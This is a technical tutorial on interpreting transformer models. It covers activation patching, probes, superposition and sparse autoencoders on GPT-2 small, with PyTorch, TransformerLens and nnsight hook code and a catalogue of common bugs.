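# Activation patching and sparse autoencoder training: first methods for interpreting transformer models

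## What activations, patching and sparse autoencoders are

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it arrives at its output. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights and produces no explanation of what they do. Researchers usually start with activations, the vectors and larger arrays of numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one prompt to the next.

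Much of the practical work uses two techniques. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the matching activation from another run, and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds an activation from a few active units out of many. Researchers hope these units are easier to understand than the activation's raw numbers. Understanding either technique requires some idea of what happens in a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output.

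### One prompt through GPT-2 small

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, is still a common model to practise on. Its 124,439,808 parameters make it tiny by today's standards. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* traces the prompt "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through it.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. This prompt becomes ten tokens, one for each of its nine words and one for the comma. Both occurrences of "my" get the number 616. The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one vector of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, so the two "my" tokens start out different.

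The result is a 10 × 768 array of numbers, which starts the residual stream. The stream is a vector at each token position, and every later part of the model adds its output to that vector. This description of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each one adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

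Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, never from later ones. Each layer has 12 heads working in parallel. From the 768 numbers at a position, a head computes a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. At the last token, "her", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the prompt's ten tokens, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the ten scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to sum the ten values, and a matrix expands the result to 768 numbers. A head that puts most of its weight on "mother" copies information about that word to the end of the prompt.

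The MLP transforms each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Interpretability researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for these 3,072 intermediate values.

Each attention layer and each MLP works on a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. With LN for this step and h for the residual stream, one layer computes:

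h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

The stream itself stays a plain sum until a final normalisation after layer 12. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at a position with one vector for each vocabulary entry. In GPT-2, the vocabulary vectors are the rows of the embedding table. The 50,257 results, called logits, are the raw scores of the candidate next tokens, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

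| Activation | Shape for the ten-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, at any one point | 10 × 768 |
| Queries, keys or values of one layer | 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention weights of one layer | 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Output of one head, once expanded | 10 × 768 |
| MLP neurons of one layer | 10 × 3,072 |
| Logits | 10 × 50,257 |

Software normally adds a leading dimension for the number of prompts in the batch. The tutorial *building gpt 2 from scratch mechanistic interpretability view* lists the same configuration and a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens.

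A single logit has no meaning on its own, because adding the same constant to all 50,257 logits leaves every probability unchanged. So researchers usually measure a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the aunt prompt, a natural pair is "sister" and "brother". A difference of 3 would make "sister" about 20 times as probable as "brother", since e³ is roughly 20.

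Because of these additions, the final vector is, leaving biases aside, the sum of the embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLPs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum in the same way, with one direct contribution per component. This requires treating the standard deviation in the last normalisation as a constant. Newer models change many details, but Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 both keep the residual stream. Llama 2 has a simpler normalisation that skips the subtraction of the mean, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", several MLPs of which only some run on each token.

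### Reading an activation and changing it

The Calvin notebook includes the logit lens, a simple way of reading activations. It applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an early point, as though the model ended there. At the token "aunt", the top-scoring tokens before the first layer include "niece", "grandmother" and "uncle".

A linear probe is a more general tool. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a very accurate probe is only evidence of a correlation. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on randomised labels. Attention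 weights have a similar weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that they indicate where information may come from, but not always what that information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

A probe on the aunt prompt might detect, at the token "mother", that the person is female, which would be unsurprising given how the word appears in ordinary text. To learn whether this activation affects the model's prediction of "sister" over "brother", a researcher has to change it, run the rest of the model, and see whether the logit difference changes.

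The least selective change is ablation, which overwrites the activation with a constant such as zero or its average. This makes the result hard to interpret because one activation holds many pieces of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing an activation removes whatever it held of all three, so if the model then answers wrongly, we can't tell which one mattered.

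Patching varies one thing and holds the others fixed. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves, for example, the MLP outputs. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", using a hook (a function that the software calls at a chosen point of the forward pass) to overwrite one MLP's output with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that MLP's output carries information about the landmark, and the model uses it. The experimenter repeats this for each MLP. The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the prompt, and swapping activations between prompts with "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would show what selects the kind of answer.

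The same selectivity limits what patching can find. If the two prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads, patching will find components that process the difference between the two people. A component that only detects that the answer should be a country does the same thing in both runs, so patching will miss it however important it is.

### Names for patching, old and new

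Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the matched prompt that doesn't produce it "corrupted". In denoising, they put clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. In noising, they put corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break it.

Other names for patching as a whole include interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend against "causal tracing" because some authors use it for denoising in general and others for one variant, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings.

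A newer use of "activation patching" causes more confusion because it refers to steering. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests four "activation patching methods", named AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, AST and CAST, as repairs for models that answer harmful requests. "Patch" here means a software fix. All four methods push activations along a direction associated with refusal to change the model's behavior. They do not swap in activations from a matched prompt to find out where something happens. A search for "activation patching" in 2026 will find both literatures, and results from one do not carry over to the other.

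### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

Patching may show that a particular vector of 768 numbers carries the difference between Rome and Paris, but it doesn't make the vector easier to interpret. The obvious next step is to ask what each number represents.

There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Directions are more promising. An example from Calvin University takes the vector for "she" in GPT-2's embedding table, subtracts the one for "he" and adds the one for "his". The token with the highest dot product with the result is "her", which suggests that a direction in the space represents grammatical gender. Researchers call a property that a model represents internally a feature, and many work on the assumption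 that features correspond to directions, though there are known exceptions.

MLP neurons should be easier to interpret, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with individual neurons. But neurons that each represent a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

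The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can do this. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

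Sparsity makes the difference because the network can remove the interference from a single active feature. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a readout along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, although neither neighbour is present. A readout along either of the two remaining directions gives about −0.81. The ReLU at the end of the network sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31s. This goes wrong when several features are active together and their interference adds up. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, an active feature is the only one active about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each is absent 99% of the time, that rises to 96%.

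Real models have far more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Training also pushes models to use these extra directions. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which share a residual stream of 768 dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that among toy models of equal dimension, those with stronger superposition have lower loss, meaning smaller errors.

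If language models use superposition, some of their neurons must be polysemantic. For example, five feature directions cannot each have their own axis when there are only two neurons, so at least one neuron must respond to several features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a model could have no more features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

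### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy results prompted much of the interest in SAEs. If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, someone who had the list could work out which directions were added together. This is possible even when the list has more directions than the vector has dimensions, because only a few are active at once. An SAE is trained to learn such a list from a large sample of activations. Its units are called latents. Many papers also call them "features", which blurs a distinction, because a latent may or may not match something the model itself represents. Readable latents don't confirm superposition either, because according to Barez and colleagues, methods of this kind can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition.

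Patching is used to find where a model computes a behaviour, for instance which layer and token position carry the landmark in the Colosseum prompt. An SAE helps identify what the activation at that layer and position contains, which might include a latent for Italian cities and another for ancient buildings. As with a probe, finding this information doesn't establish that the model uses it. To learn whether the latent for Italian cities affects the answer "Rome", one has to change it and see how the logits respond.

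As of September 2025, Neel Nanda, Heimersheim's co-author, was telling newcomers to learn four essential techniques first: activation patching, linear probes, using SAEs, and maximum activating dataset examples, which means collecting the passages of text on which a neuron or latent is most active. He says a beginner should understand each well enough to code it on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. For SAEs, a beginner has to be able to write code that uses one but doesn't need to train one. He considers steering vectors and direct logit attribution, which measures what a single component adds to a token's logit, nice to have.

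## Reading and changing activations in GPT-2 small

A first experiment can use the aunt prompt from the previous section, "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". The experimenter runs GPT-2 small on it and saves the residual stream after layer 5, then runs the model again with the output of attention head 3 in layer 5 set to zero. The choice of head is arbitrary. Interpretability code nearly always counts from zero, so this is the fourth head of the sixth layer. The change in the logit difference between " sister" and " brother" from the first run to the second shows how much the head matters to this prediction.

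Researchers commonly write such experiments in plain PyTorch, in TransformerLens or in nnsight. The three versions below share this setup, which loads the model from Hugging Face's Transformers library:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
name = "openai-community/gpt2"
prompt = "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
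model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
ids = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt").input_ids   # 1 x 10
sister = tokenizer(" sister").input_ids[0]
brother = tokenizer(" brother").input_ids[0]

def diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, sister] - logits[0, -1, brother]).item()
```

The spaces before "sister" and "brother" matter, because GPT-2's tokenizer gives a word a different number when a space precedes it.

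Beginners often leave out the `set_grad_enabled` line. By default, PyTorch keeps the intermediate results of every forward pass for as long as the logits exist, in case they are needed for gradients, so a loop that collects the logits of a few hundred prompts can fill a GPU's memory. This experiment uses no gradients, so the code can switch them off at the start.

### Plain PyTorch hooks

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, `model.transformer.h[5]` is layer 5, and `attn` and `mlp` are modules inside it. A hook attaches to one of these modules.

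```python
saved = {}

def save_residual(module, args, output):
    saved["resid_5"] = output.clone()

def zero_head_3(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[:, :, 192:256] = 0
    return (z,)

layer = model.transformer.h[5]

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(save_residual)
before = model(ids).logits
handle.remove()

handle = layer.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_head_3)
after = model(ids).logits
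handle.remove()

print(diff(before), diff(after))
```

Registering a hook adds the function to a list that the module keeps, without running it, and returns a handle for removing it later. When `model(ids)` runs, PyTorch calls `save_residual` after layer 5 computes its output, passing it the module, its inputs and its output. According to PyTorch's documentation, these inputs include only positional arguments, so the hook doesn't receive anything the model passes by keyword. If the function returns None, the model continues with the original output. Any other return value replaces the output, and every later layer computes from the replacement. `save_residual` has no return statement, so it returns None and reads the output without changing it.

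`zero_head_3` is a pre-hook on `c_proj`, the 768 × 768 matrix that turns the heads' results into the attention layer's output. PyTorch calls a pre-hook just before the module runs, and the hook can replace the module's inputs. The input to `c_proj` holds the results of the 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers each, so head 3 occupies positions 192 to 255. The matrix then mixes all the heads into all 768 output numbers, so no slice of the output belongs to any one head. Zeroing head 3's 64 inputs removes exactly what it would have added to the residual stream. The bias of `c_proj` stays because it belongs to the layer as a whole.

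The change in the logit difference includes indirect effects as well as the head's direct contribution, because the MLP of layer 5 and all six later layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream. Some of them may partly compensate for the loss. If the difference fell from 3 to 2, "sister" would go from about 20 times as probable as "brother" to about 7 times. That would show that the head's output matters here, but zero ablation can't show which part of that output was responsible.

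If the two printed numbers are exactly equal, the likeliest cause is a bug. One common culprit is a leaked hook, a hook from an earlier run that is still on the model. Suppose the second call to `model` stops with an error. Python never reaches `handle.remove()`, and the ablation stays in place. When the experimenter fixes the error and runs the cell again, the "before" run has its head zeroed too, and the difference between the runs disappears. Redefining the function doesn't help, because the module still holds the old one. Registering a new hook under the same variable name makes things worse by discarding the old handle. The simplest protection is a `with` statement:

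```python
with layer.register_forward_hook(save_residual):
    before = model(ids).logits
```

PyTorch then removes the hook when the block ends, even if it ends in an error. If a hook has leaked and its handle is gone, reloading the model removes the hook.

The two calls to `clone` also prevent accidental changes to shared tensors. Without the first, `saved["resid_5"]` would share memory with the tensor the model goes on using. If another hook later zeroed part of that tensor in place, the saved values would change too, and the record of the unedited run would be wrong. In-place edits take effect even when a hook returns `None`, so a hook meant only for reading can alter the run by accident.

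One can check the edit by saving the residual stream after layers 4 and 5 in both runs. The saved values should be identical after layer 4, because the edit comes later, and should differ after layer 5.

### Where to put a hook

Most experiments on a model like this use one of a few places. For the ten-token prompt, with the batch dimension in front, these are:

| Activation in layer 5 | Shape | Hugging Face module | TransformerLens 3 name |
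|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 1 × 10 × 768 | output of `h[5]` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Head outputs before mixing | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 | input of `h[5].attn.c_proj`, as 1 × 10 × 768 | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` |
| Attention pattern | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 | second output of `h[5].attn` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` |
| Attention output after mixing | 1 × 10 × 768 | first output of `h[5].attn` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` |
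| MLP output | 1 × 10 × 768 | output of `h[5].mlp` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |

The residual stream at a position contains everything the model has computed there so far, so replacing it replaces the contributions of all earlier layers at once. Hooking a layer's attention or MLP output instead makes it possible to change that layer's contribution alone.

Attention weights, also called the attention pattern, are awkward to read and change in plain PyTorch. Hugging Face's default attention code is built for speed and doesn't return the weights, so the user has to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`. Even then, a forward hook on the attention module runs after the heads have used the weights, so it can read them, but changing them there doesn't affect the output.

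TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the library's reference for names and shapes, omits the batch dimension from the attention pattern's shape, so it helps to print the shape before indexing. It also lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. TransformerLens' source code for GPT-2's attention (2026) shows that the hook is on the attention output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The sum appears at `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in`, the input of the next normalisation. Adding `blocks.5.hook_in` to `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` should give the same values.

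### TransformerLens 3

TransformerLens is a library for reading and changing the activations of transformer models. Until 2026 it used its own transformer implementation. Contributors had to fit each new model family into it, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible bug. On 17 April 2026, its maintainer announced a new design in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). A new class, TransformerBridge, wraps the Hugging Face model in a common set of hook points, with one adapter for each architecture. It supported 48 architectures at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. Most tutorials written before April 2026 use the old class, HookedTransformer. Code written for that class still runs, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. TransformerBridge also leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged, whereas HookedTransformer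 adjusted them on loading, so some activations will not match those in older tutorials.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

tl = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name)
tokens = tl.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

before, cache = tl.run_with_cache(
    tokens, names_filter="blocks.5.hook_out")
resid_5 = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]

def zero_head_3(z, hook):
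    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

after = tl.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in", zero_head_3)])
print(diff(before), diff(after))
```

TransformerLens also uses PyTorch forward hooks. *The Hook System*, from its documentation, describes a hook point as a module that passes its input through unchanged, placed at a named position in the model. Because a hook point is a module, PyTorch can attach a forward hook to it. This lets the library reach places such as the attention pattern, where the Hugging Face code has no convenient module. For GPT-2, the bridge computes attention itself and passes the pattern through its hook point before the heads use it, so edits there change the output.

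The hook function receives the activation and the hook point, whose `name` attribute lets one function handle many hook points. As in PyTorch, returning None leaves the activation unchanged, and returning a tensor of the same shape replaces it. The library gives the heads their own dimension, so the code can index head 3 instead of positions 192 to 255.

`run_with_cache` attaches a saving hook to every hook point that the filter selects, runs the model once, and returns the logits with a dictionary of activations. `run_with_hooks` attaches the given functions for one run. Both remove their hooks afterwards, even after an error. Hooks attached with `add_hook` stay on the model and can affect later runs until the user calls `reset_hooks()`.

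In the mid-2026 TransformerLens source code, `run_with_hooks` silently skips any hook name it can't find. A typo in the name therefore leaves the run unchanged, which can lead to the false conclusion that the head does nothing. `add_hook` raises an error instead. Older names such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` still work through aliases, but these may be removed in version 4, so new code should use the names in the table.

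The library also puts a beginning-of-text token in front of a prompt by default, partly because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other position is relevant. The aunt prompt then has 11 tokens, every position moves by one, and the logits no longer match those from plain PyTorch. Setting `prepend_bos=False` prevents this in `to_tokens`, but `run_with_cache` ignores the setting when its input is a string. Tokenising once and passing the same tokens to both calls avoids the problem. Differences of about 0.001 may remain because the bridge uses the slower attention code.

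`run_with_cache` detaches each saved tensor from the gradient record but doesn't clone it, so the output of layer 5 and the input of layer 6 can share memory. Writing `resid_5[:, 0] = 0` changes that cache entry and any other entry that shares its memory. Cloning a cached activation before editing it prevents this.

### What a cache costs

For one short prompt, memory hardly matters. The residual stream after layer 5 takes 10 × 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 30 KiB. Problems start when a working notebook moves to a realistic batch. With 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the same activation takes:

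32 × 1,024 × 768 × 4 bytes = 96 MiB

Without a filter, `run_with_cache` keeps the activations at every hook point in the model. Some of what that includes for this batch:

| Activations kept | Memory |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 5 | 96 MiB |
| Residual stream after each of the 12 layers | 1.1 GiB |
| MLP neurons of all layers, before the nonlinear function | 4.5 GiB |
| Attention scores and attention patterns of all layers | 36 GiB |

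The last row is large because attention has one number for every pair of positions in every head. For a prompt of n tokens, one layer's pattern has 12 × n² numbers, so doubling the prompt length quadruples its size. The residual stream at one layer has 768 × n numbers, so the pattern is larger for any prompt over 64 tokens.

Most experiments need only a few of these activations, and `names_filter` restricts the cache to them. It accepts a name, a list of names or a function that returns True for the wanted names. To keep the residual stream after every layer:

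```python
wanted = [f"blocks.{i}.hook_out" for i in range(12)]
logits, cache = tl.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=wanted)
```

Older tutorials often filter activations by the end of the name, for instance `hook_resid_post`. With the new names, filtering for the ending `hook_out` instead matches the attention outputs, MLP outputs, queries, keys and values as well as the residual stream.

The logits for this batch take 6.1 GiB, with or without a cache. If an experiment only needs activations up to layer 5, passing `stop_at_layer=6` ends the run before layer 6, so the logits are never computed. If it only needs the logits at the last position, saving `logits[:, -1].clone()` is enough. Without the clone, the slice keeps the full 6.1 GiB tensor in memory. If GPU memory is the bottleneck, `device="cpu"` moves the cached activations to CPU memory and leaves the model on the GPU.

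### nnsight's tracing block

With nnsight, the experimenter writes the intervention as a block of ordinary code instead of a function:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

ns = TransformersModel(name, dispatch=True)

with ns.trace(prompt):
    resid_5 = ns.transformer.h[5].output.clone().save()
    before = ns.output.logits.save()

with ns.trace(prompt):
    ns.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 192:256] = 0
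    after = ns.output.logits.save()

print(diff(before), diff(after))
```

The module names and the layout of the heads are Hugging Face's. The syntax is that of NNsight 0.8, whose latest release, 0.8.4, came out in November 2026. In that version, a GPT-2 layer outputs a plain tensor, but the attention module returns a tuple, so NNsight's instructions use `.output[0]` there.

The code inside the block runs during the forward pass, although it looks like ordinary Python that finishes before the program moves on. According to nnsight's guide from April 2026, shortly before version 0.8, the library exits the block before any of its code has run, extracts the code and starts it in a separate thread. When the thread comes to `.output` or `.input`, it pauses until the model reaches that module, where a PyTorch hook supplies the value. The model waits while the thread works with the value, then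 continues. So nnsight still depends on hooks, but it registers and removes them itself.

A registered hook applies to every run until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook can affect later runs. A tracing block avoids this problem because it applies to only one run, but its code must access layers in the order the model computes them. For example, a block can't read layer 6 and then layer 5, because the model has already passed layer 5 by then.

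Values inside the block are also lost when it ends, unless the code marks them with `.save()`. Beginners with nnsight often forget this and have to run the trace again. Saving doesn't copy the value, so if a block saves a layer's output and then sets it to zero in place, the saved value will also be zero. The example uses `clone` to prevent this.

Older explanations of nnsight can mislead on this point. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the block records operations as a graph and the library executes the graph after the block ends, so the variables inside the block are placeholders. In version 0.8, `.output` gives the real tensor once the model reaches that module.

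### Choosing between them

The 2024 paper compares plain PyTorch hooks with nnsight by making the same edit in both. The edit sets three MLP neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which turns a continuation like "truth" into one like "lie". It takes six lines with a PyTorch pre-hook and three with nnsight. The difference is small for a single edit but grows in experiments that read and change many places in one run. nnsight can also send the same code to a remote server that hosts a model too large for the user's machine.

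TransformerLens is the most convenient of the three for learning and for work on individual heads and attention patterns, because names and shapes stay mostly the same across model families. Its drawback is an extra layer of software between the user and the model, which has its own defaults and can fail without raising an error. Plain PyTorch needs no extra library and works on any model whose modules the user can name. It suits experiments that only touch whole layers, attention outputs or MLP outputs.

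Senthil Kumar (2026) ran an experiment of this last kind in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, a study of how well Alibaba's Qwen3 models follow instructions with their reasoning mode on and off. The code registers forward hooks on three modules in every layer: `self_attn`, for the attention output after mixing; `mlp`, for the MLP output; and the layer itself, for the residual stream. That makes 84 hooks on the smallest model (28 layers) and 120 on the largest one patched (40 layers). Each hook captures a tensor of shape 1 × L × D, where L is the length of the prompt in tokens and D is the width of the residual stream. The code turns gradients off for the run that fills the cache, detaches the saved tensors, moves them to main memory, and removes the hooks before the next run. Senthil Kumar avoided TransformerLens and nnsight so that the same code would work on other models with the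 Llama module layout.

Registering hooks in a loop like this has a pitfall of its own. If the hook function refers to the loop variable, it will look up that variable when it runs, by which time the loop has finished, and all the hooks will save under the name of the last layer. The usual solution is a small function that takes the name and returns a hook:

```python
def saver(key):
    def hook(module, args, output):
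        saved[key] = output.clone()
    return hook

handles = [block.register_forward_hook(saver(i))
           for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
```

The Qwen3 code also has to handle text generation. The model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, then runs once more for each new token, normally with only that token as input. A hook that overwrites the prompt's activations would fire on every pass and write old values over the new tokens' activations. Senthil Kumar's hook therefore does nothing when the input length is 1.

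That code's option for patching a single attention head is best avoided because it doesn't isolate a head. It splits the attention output into head-sized blocks after the output projection, when every head has already contributed to every number, so each block is just a slice of the residual stream's coordinates. The study's reported results aren't affected because they come from patches to whole components. To isolate a head in Qwen3, the hook has to go on the input of the output projection, as with `c_proj` in GPT-2.

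## How hooks go wrong on other models and library versions

Hook code that works on GPT-2 small can run without errors on another model and still give wrong results. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes a case from patching three larger models. The study appeared in March, and a July revision added a diagnosis of the fault.

Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with a right and a wrong answer of one token. The model processes the question followed by the right answer, then the question followed by the wrong one. Marín replaced the residual stream entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with the one from the right-answer run, and computed

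recovery = (patched − wrong run) / (right run − wrong run)

where each term is the logit of the right answer. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it brought the logit all the way up to its value in the right-answer run.

In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1 or higher at every depth, including the first layer, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín attributes this to the code matching saved activations to layers by index. StableLM-2's layers sat in a differently named module, where the indices did not line up. Whichever layer the code patched, it inserted an activation from near the end of the model, which already contained most of the right-answer run's result. The layers after the patch then processed that activation again, which may have pushed recovery above 1.

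Only the values above 1 are a reliable sign of an invalid patch here, though Marín also took the full recovery at the first layer as one. If the two runs differ only in their last token, replacing the whole residual stream at any layer turns the wrong-answer run into the right-answer run from that layer on. At the first layer, this is the same as swapping the token. Recovery should therefore be exactly 1 at every layer of every model.

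That makes the results for the other two models suspect as well. Average recovery was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and small and noisy in Mistral 7B. Marín reads this as evidence that no single layer is responsible, but a complete patch could not produce those numbers. The code may have used sample answers like those in the paper's appendix, which are whole sentences. In that case, patching one position would leave many other differences between the runs.

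Marín's corrected code saves and patches activations through the same kind of hook on the same module, so the indices always match. Marín excluded the StableLM-2 result and has not yet rerun the experiment.

Hugging Face's `output_hidden_states=True` option can lead to a similar mistake. For GPT-2 small it returns 13 tensors, starting with the input to layer 0, so the output of layer 5 is at index 6. The last tensor has also been through the final normalisation, so it doesn't match the output of layer 11. Marín found that in Transformers 4.40 and later this option can also conflict with a user's own pre-hooks, causing endless recursion or silently filling the output with NaNs (invalid numbers).

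### When a layer returns something else

A hook also depends on the type of object a module returns. NNsight's examples for version 0.6.2 zero the output of a GPT-2 layer like this:

```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0
```

The layer used to return a tuple with the residual stream as its first item, so older code selected it with `[0]`. NNsight's examples for version 0.8 use `.output[:] = 0` because the layer now returns the tensor itself. On a tensor, `[0]` selects the first prompt of the batch. The older code still works for a single prompt, but in a batch of 32 it edits only the first, so the average effect comes out far too small.

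`output[0][:, -1]`, which used to select the last token of every prompt, now selects the last of the 768 coordinates at every token of the first prompt, without raising an error. The longer form `output[0][:, -1, :]` does raise an error.

The change came from Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose modules nnsight wraps. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers began returning tensors in Transformers 4.54, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. GPT-2's layers have since changed in the same way. These changes were probably part of a clean-up that Hugging Face describes in *Tracing model intermediate outputs*. Each model's own code used to collect the layers' hidden states and attention weights into tuples, and shared code now does this.

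GPT-2's attention module still returns a tuple, so a general hook should handle both cases:

```python
def tensor_of(output):
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
```

Dumas's library, nnterp, handles this by wrapping nnsight and giving layers the same names in every supported architecture, and `model.layers_output[5]` is always the tensor. When it loads a model, it tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 if the user has enabled them, that edits affect the output, and that skipping layers works. These tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day.

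According to nnterp's documentation, even an untested architecture is probably working correctly if it loads successfully. Dumas's paper describes the tests more cautiously, as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. For example, a shape test can't distinguish an attention output from an MLP output, since both are 1 × 10 × 768 for the aunt prompt.

Module names can change too. The release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* show how version 5 can merge a model's query, key and value matrices into one module as it loads the weights. A hook on the old query module then has nothing to attach to.

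### Weight processing

The adjustments that TransformerLens's older HookedTransformer class makes to a model's weights preserve its predictions but make some analyses easier. TransformerBridge makes them only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which TransformerLens recommends for code that relies on the old behaviour. That call makes four changes by default:

| Setting | What it does | Activations it changes |
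|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves the scale and shift of each normalisation into the next matrix | Normalised inputs to attention and MLPs |
| `center_writing_weights` | Makes every vector that a component adds to the residual stream average zero | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves the value biases into the attention layer's output bias | Values, head outputs before mixing |
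| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the average vocabulary vector from all of them | Logits, all by the same amount at a given position |

Folding works because a normalisation ends by multiplying by a scale γ and adding a shift β, and the next step multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. With γ written as a diagonal matrix, the two steps combine into one:

W(γx + β) + b = (Wγ)x + (Wβ + b)

Centring the residual stream doesn't change GPT-2's predictions because every later normalisation subtracts the mean. It would change the predictions of Llama models, whose normalisation skips that subtraction. Moving the value biases is safe because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head adds its value bias exactly once, whichever tokens it attends to.

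If an experimenter saves a head's output from a TransformerBridge with the original weights and patches it into a HookedTransformer with processed weights, the value bias is counted twice. The saved output already includes it, and the HookedTransformer adds it again later. The prediction then changes even if the head did the same thing in both runs, and this change looks like an effect of the patch.

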